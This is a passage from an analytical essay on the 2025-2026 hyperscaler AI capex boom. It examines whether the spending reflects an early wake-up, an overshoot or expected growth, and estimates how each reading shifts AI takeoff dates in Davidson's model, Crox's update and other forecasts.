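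Once the boom was under way, a forecast that repeated the previous year's growth rate would have missed by less than 10% in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* used a similar method, extending 70% annual growth to project $770 billion for 2026, more than analysts and company statements suggested at the time. Epoch AI also projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the companies spent $156.1 billion.

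But that trend began with the boom. People who followed it correctly predicted that the boom would continue in 2025 and 2026, although the same rule applied at the start of 2024 would have predicted a small fall in spending. That matters because the wake-up question is mostly about why growth changed.

Some people who expected a steep rise, such as Aschenbrenner, also expected powerful AI soon. The hyperscalers may not have shared their reasons, but the overlap makes it harder to say that everyone expected the growth regardless of their views on automation.

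### What ordinary demand can't easily explain

Customers wanted more AI. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* puts hyperscalers' revenue from cloud services, social media and search at $301 billion in the second quarter of 2025, twice its level in early 2021. Synergy estimates that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter on top of these services' existing growth. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing only three- to fourfold. They cautioned that direct comparisons are difficult.

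Total revenue growth didn't speed up, however. Revenue doubled between early 2021 and mid-2025, which is about 18% a year, and Synergy's average for the last two years of that period is also 18%. If generative AI added $50 billion a quarter during those two years, growth in the rest of the business must have slowed to about 8% a year. AI may have replaced some of the older growth instead of adding to it.

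Capex grew far faster than the cash flow that funds it. Capex was rising about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, CreditSights expected capex that year to equal 46% of sales at Alphabet, 47% at Microsoft, 54% at Meta and 86% at Oracle. Companies don't need to spend that much to keep up with 18% revenue growth, so they must expect sales to grow considerably faster. That expectation requires some belief about how much more work AI will do.

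The acceleration in 2025 and 2026 is the hardest fact to fit, because growth usually slows as the sums get larger.

Some of this acceleration comes from using calendar-year totals. Suppose capex was flat until the middle of 2023 and then grew at a steady 70% a year. The yearly totals would show growth of about 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, close to the 56% and 73% in Vanguard's series, even though growth had not sped up after mid-2023. The 2025 figure therefore needs little further explanation. But the same steady growth would give 70% in 2026, so the forecast 87% would be a real acceleration in dollar spending.

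Chip sales show no such acceleration. Epoch AI estimates on its dashboard that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, after inflation. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips must be growing by a factor of about 2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68, or 68% a year. That almost matches Epoch's 70% trend for capex. Higher component prices and more spending on buildings and power could explain why total capex grew faster than that in 2026.

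That leaves steady growth of about 70% a year, more than twice the rate before the boom. The five hyperscalers' share of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, and analysts' forecasts compiled by S&P Global (2026) put it at 52% in 2028. Ordinary demand would justify that much investment only if the companies' revenue grew much faster than it did in 2025.

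## What each reading implies for takeoff dates

Money is only one of the inputs that make AI more capable, so a boom or bust in spending can move the date of takeoff by much less than its size suggests.

### How much progress comes from spending

Because effective compute is a product, the part of its growth that comes from spending is a ratio of logarithms:

spending's share = log(yearly growth factor of spending) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

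When Crox updated Davidson's model in early 2025, he put growth in spending on the largest training run at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in effective compute at about 12-fold. On a log scale, spending accounts for 37% of the growth in effective compute. At 12-fold a year, crossing Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude would take 3.7 years. If spending stopped growing but the other inputs kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow 4.8-fold a year and the crossing would take 5.9 years.

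Spending carries more weight in newer figures. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold. Together, these rates imply 5.2-fold annual growth in training computation, well within Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The dashboard gives no rate for algorithms, so the second row below still uses Crox's threefold rate.

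| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Spending's share | Years to cross four OOMs | Years if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crox, early 2025 | 12-fold | 37% | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Epoch AI, late 2026, algorithms 3-fold | 15.6-fold | 46% | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| The same, algorithms 1.5-fold | 7.8-fold | 61% | 4.5 | 11.5 |
| The same, algorithms 16-fold | 83-fold | 28% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The last two rows show how much depends on algorithms, the input researchers find hardest to measure. Crox used 1.5-fold in his cautious scenario because some critics think the usual estimates confuse running existing models more cheaply with making new, larger ones better. The high figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post whose estimates correspond, at several levels of capability, to a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of matching that level. Matching a known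 result is probably easier than going beyond it, so 16-fold is likely too high for the frontier.

This arithmetic leaves out AI's own contribution to research. In Davidson's full simulation, crossing the gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone and five with AI automating research and production. He puts the speed-up at about 2.5-fold. If it applied equally to Crox's figures, the crossing would take 1.5 years with growing spending and 2.4 years with frozen spending, a delay of less than a year.

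It also treats algorithmic progress as independent of spending, which understates the harm a freeze would do. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and in Davidson's model a shortage of computation can slow this work. If flat spending also slowed algorithmic progress from threefold to twofold a year, Crox's 5.9 years would become 7.9.

Both calculations follow the cost of one training run, so neither concerns capex directly. In a test closer to the boom, Crox raised the growth of world semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, and takeoff moved by only about four months. Hyperscaler capex has grown faster than that, but the small effect suggests that total chip spending has little influence on takeoff timing in Davidson's model.

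### If the boom is an early wake-up

If the boom is an early wake-up, it brings forward spending that Davidson expected mostly in the 2030s. The AI chip market was about $20 billion in 2022 and would have reached about $45 billion in 2026 at the growth he expected before wake-up. Two thirds of Goldman Sachs's estimate for AI data centres and power in 2026 is about $510 billion, 11 times as much. This overstates the gap, because the $510 billion includes servers and networking as well as chips.

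An elevenfold increase is about one OOM, which is how much effective compute grows in a year at the pace in Crox's update. So even if laboratories had used all the extra equipment to make their largest runs bigger, the boom would have brought AI's next milestones forward by about a year. A given amount of extra money saves more time when algorithms improve more slowly. At the 0.4 OOMs a year that Davidson expected in the later part of takeoff, the same equipment would have saved more than two and a half years.

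Spending that has already risen also has less room to rise again. Davidson caps the cost of the largest single training run at 1% of world GDP, or about $1.2 trillion today. GPT-4.5 cost about a three-thousandth of that. The cap doesn't apply to total AI capex, which Epoch AI expected in May 2026 to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output and 3% of American GDP.

If a single training run can use at most 10% of a year's AI computation, as Davidson assumed, a $1.2 trillion run requires the world to spend $12 trillion a year on AI computation, a tenth of world GDP. In his simulations, AI can usually do every cognitive task before spending gets that high. Spending on AI equipment had to grow about 600-fold from its 2022 level to reach $12 trillion. It has grown roughly 25-fold so far and would have to grow another 24-fold. In logarithmic terms, the boom has used up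 half of the growth that was available in 2022.

The other half will be harder to get. OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, so taking over every chip would multiply their computing power only five- to sevenfold. Epoch AI thinks that growth beyond that point at the recent pace would require an economic transformation. It doesn't expect progress to stall, because the stock of chips keeps growing for years even if capex is flat, chips keep improving, and companies can train new models with the computers they have.

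The same limits affect how long takeoff lasts. Davidson found that takeoff is faster if companies can still increase the largest training run's share of the world's chips when takeoff begins. For a gap of four OOMs, the table uses his simple rates of 0.7 OOMs a year while that share is rising and 0.4 OOMs a year afterwards. It leaves out AI's contribution to research.

| Room left to raise the share when takeoff begins | Length of takeoff |
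|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| One OOM | about 8 years |
| Two OOMs | just under 6 years |

A wake-up that used this room before takeoff began would therefore make takeoff start sooner and last longer. That has not happened yet, since GPT-4.5 was about 1.5 orders of magnitude below the share that Davidson thought possible. A laboratory could still make a sudden jump by putting a large part of its computing power into one run. To exceed the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's cost relative to that year's equipment spending, the largest run of 2027 would have to cost more than about $5 billion.

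### If the boom is an overshoot

If lenders and shareholders stop funding the build-out, takeoff comes later. The length of the delay depends on computing power, which falls much less than spending because a bankrupt data centre's chips usually go to a new owner, and each year's new chips add to the stock even when companies buy fewer of them.

Companies bought about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If they bought 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026, the world would have about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. This rough projection assumes that a dollar keeps buying 49% more performance each year, that nobody retires old chips, and that the largest training run grows with the total stock of chips. It also assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, except in the last row.

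| Spending on AI chips after 2026 | Growth in chip stock, 2026 to 2029 | Time to make three years' worth of trend progress |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 16-fold | 3 years |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 5.3-fold | 3.7 years |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 3.2-fold | 4.1 years |
| The same, and algorithms improve only twofold a year | 3.2-fold | 5.6 years |

Halving chip purchases delays takeoff by about a year, and slower research adds another year and a half. The total delay would therefore depend heavily on whether laboratories could keep their researchers and give them enough computation for experiments. OpenAI would find this harder than Google because it relies on investors to cover its losses.

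Cheaper computation would make up for part of the delay. If rents fell by half, a laboratory with a fixed budget could use twice as many chips, a gain of 0.3 OOMs, or about four months of progress at the trend rate in the table. The gain would happen only once, and only for laboratories that still had money.

Crox's cautious scenario, which he compares to an "AI winter", suggests what a longer slump would look like. Growth in training computation slows from fourfold a year to 1.5-fold by the early 2030s, algorithms also improve 1.5-fold a year, and the hardest tasks take more computation than in his central case. Full automation then comes around 2036. In that scenario, each leading company spends between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars a year on training hardware. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, so spending would have to fall a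 long way to match the scenario.

How long a bust would delay takeoff depends as much on its cause as on its size. If competition pushed prices down while AI kept improving, the loss of funding would be the main cause of delay. If investors left because AI had stopped improving on difficult work, takeoff would already have been further away than they thought, and more money might not have brought it much closer. One critic of Davidson's model describes a version of the second case, in which AI automates the easy tasks, a shortage of good data holds up the hard ones, and investment then falls. The model can't represent this sequence because it doesn't include data shortages or investors pulling out.

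### If forecasters already expected the growth

If spending rises as a forecast assumed, the rise is no reason to change the forecast. Someone who assumed in 2023 that training costs would rise 2.4-fold a year should keep the same takeoff date after seeing them do so, though evidence about what AI can do may still change it.

This applies only to forecasts that had the right growth rate. Davidson was close on the cost of the largest training run but far too low on the world's spending on AI chips. Anyone who relied on both forecasts would keep the first but would have to raise the number of chips available for research, for running finished models and for larger training runs later.

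On this reading, the wake-up is still to come, but it could no longer work quite as Davidson described. Capex was already growing much faster than he expected it to grow even after the wake-up, so most of any further acceleration in training would have to come from giving a single run a larger share of the world's chips. At the rate he expected, raising that share from GPT-4.5's 0.3% to 10% would take four to five years. If the wake-up came just before takeoff, most of this increase would happen during takeoff and make it faster.

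Without a wake-up, growth in training costs would have to slow by the early 2030s. The cost of the largest training run would pass Davidson's cap of 1% of world GDP in about 2033 if it grew 2.4-fold a year, or in 2030 if it grew 3.5-fold. Crox assumed that growth in training computation would slow from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by 2030, because keeping up the old pace would eventually cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. He thought companies were unlikely to spend that much unless AI seemed very close to full automation.

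### What happens when Davidson's model gets newer inputs

People often summarise Crox's rerun as moving the date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. He changed both the growth of inputs and the estimate of how much AI could already automate, and he reported the effect of each change alone.

| Version of the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | about 2040 |
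| Faster growth in training computation and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Revised estimate of what AI could already automate | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 is earlier than the 2043 median of Davidson's random simulations because it comes from a single run with his preferred inputs. Davidson's summary gives 2044 for such a run, but he adds that it comes about five years earlier if AI can make up for less training by running longer on each problem. The interactive version probably includes this tradeoff.

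The revised estimate of automation lowers the compute needed for the final training run, which Davidson had put at 10^36 FLOP. Crox estimated that the systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train. Davidson had estimated that going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more training compute. A little over five of those remained, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, or 1/5,000 of Davidson's figure.

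The effect of each change on the takeoff date depends on which comes first, because each matters less once the other is in place. Faster inputs bring the date forward by about five years if they come first and about three if they come second. The revised estimate of automation brings it forward by about eight years if it comes first and six if it comes second. Averaged over both orders, inputs explain a little under two fifths of the shift, although Crox attributes about half to them.

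Only a small part of this came from spending. Davidson's original settings already had the cost of the largest training run growing about 2.1-fold a year until 2030, compared with 2.5-fold in Crox's update. On a log scale, that difference accounts for about a ninth of the increase in effective compute growth, and algorithms and better hardware account for the rest. If the dates shifted in proportion, faster spending growth brought full automation forward by only a few months. The comparison is less reliable after 2030, because the original settings stop the largest run's share of chips from rising.

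Crox's headline date of 2030 is the average of three scenarios that he worked out separately in a spreadsheet. Full automation arrives in 2026 in his aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 or 2036 in the cautious one. The aggressive scenario had AI doing more than a third of research tasks by 2025, which did not happen.

In the central scenario, the leading systems of 2027 also trained in data centres that cost about $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion. Crox later agreed that data centres would very likely cost more than he had assumed. He also pointed out that GPT-4.5 took only about 5% of OpenAI's computing budget, whereas he had imagined nearer half. That partly reconciles the forecast with the $35 billion site, which can do much more than one training run. But it also means that the cost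 of a training run doesn't show whether a laboratory can afford everything else it needs.

### An early wake-up with a late finish

In Davidson's model, an early wake-up can mean late full automation. A critic who read the model's code found that wake-up comes sooner if the hardest tasks need more computation and the requirement for 20% of tasks stays the same.

The reason is that the code calculates the requirements for all the easier tasks from just two numbers, the computation needed for full automation and the size of the effective FLOP gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap as a unit and sets each threshold a certain number of units below the top:

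- 50% of tasks: 4 units below
- 20% of tasks: 7 units below
- 10% of tasks: 8.5 units below
- 5% of tasks: 9.5 units below

A wider gap makes each unit larger and lowers the thresholds below 20%. In the critic's example, the requirement for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, which widens the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven. The table shows the effective FLOP needed in each case.

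| Tasks automated | Original settings | Harder final tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 |

The wake-up condition now needs a tenth of the computation, and wake-up arrives about two and a half years earlier, but full automation comes later. In Davidson's table, full automation moves from 2044 to 2050 in a similar case, with the requirement at 10^39 and a gap of six orders of magnitude.

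The critic argued that Davidson had built this relationship into the model without defending it. Learning that the hardest work needs long and expensive training isn't obviously a reason to think simple office tasks are easier to automate. The critic rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20% were fixed fractions of the 20% requirement. In that version, harder final tasks no longer bring wake-up forward, and takeoff in the example lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

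Davidson can reasonably reply that if tasks beyond 20% are spread over a wide range of difficulty, the easier ones may well be too. He also expected the real pattern to differ from the one in the code, whose shape he had chosen partly for convenience. The critic claimed only that results about the timing of wake-up depend on an assumption most users never see, not that the new version was correct.

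An early wake-up could mean that every level of automation needs less computation than Davidson thought, in which case full automation is closer. It could also mean that easy and hard tasks are further apart than he thought, which implies a long takeoff. We can't tell from spending which is true, so it's hard to date takeoff from the boom. How quickly AI moves from the easier paid tasks to the harder ones would be better evidence.

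### How forecasters use investment now

By 2026, some forecasters had begun using AI revenue in their forecasts. AI Futures Project predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the date in three ways, using revenue, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the length of coding tasks that AI can finish.

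The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder. They relate revenue to the index instead of to time so that a slowdown in data-centre construction, which would slow AI's improvement, also slows revenue growth in the forecast.

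Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the method ignores both. Partly for that reason, the forecasters assume that revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year instead of continuing at tenfold. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is just below their range. One quarter is weak evidence, but if growth continued at that rate, the method would give a slightly later date.

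They trust the programming method most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made programmers twice as productive and that the improvement over unaided work doubled every five months. If an automated coder means a 20-fold speed-up, the improvement has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings. That would take 21 months, putting the date around spring 2028. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

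Investment affects these forecasts mainly by determining how much computation AI companies will have. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that growth in computation and in the number of researchers slows in the later years of its model. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, said that the project had not updated these inputs since December 2025 and that he now expected more capital spending. The boom's growth in 2026 was therefore a reason to move the dates slightly earlier, but other evidence moved them more. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

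The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about what further spending will buy. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it got them right. According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, he considers this inefficient because the model may write a long chain of reasoning before it learns whether its answer was correct, so it gets much less information from each word than in ordinary training.

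Ord thought companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as a model's initial training. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of the cost of initial training, that increase less than doubles the total cost. Another tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. He thought companies had enough computing power for that too, but progress would then depend much more on rising budgets. If he is right, an overshoot would delay takeoff by more than the earlier projection suggests.

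Epoch AI expects the slowdown to come later and attributes it to the limit on the leading laboratories' share of the world's chips. It says on its dashboard that growth in training computation, power and costs is likely to continue through 2030. It also finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, with no sign of slowing. However, Ord had warned in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that benchmarks might miss a slowdown. Companies concentrate reinforcement learning on skills that are easy to check, which benchmarks also tend to measure.

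### Dates, speeds and signs to watch

The estimates below combine the calculations above. They describe the effect of spending alone, with no change in views about how hard AI is to build.

| Reading | Effect on the date of takeoff | Effect on its speed | Next observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early wake-up | Earlier by up to about a year, if laboratories use the extra chips for larger training runs | Faster while laboratories can raise their share of the world's chips, slower afterwards | A single training run in 2027 that costs more than about $5 billion |
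| Speculative overshoot | Later by about a year if chip spending halves, and by two to three years if research slows too | Slower while money is short, with some relief from cheap used chips | Cuts to the hyperscalers' spending plans for 2027, along with falling rents for older chips |
| Growth expected before automation | No change | Faster if a later wake-up concentrates more of the world's chips on one run | Training costs that keep rising 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year without a jump in the largest run's share of chips |
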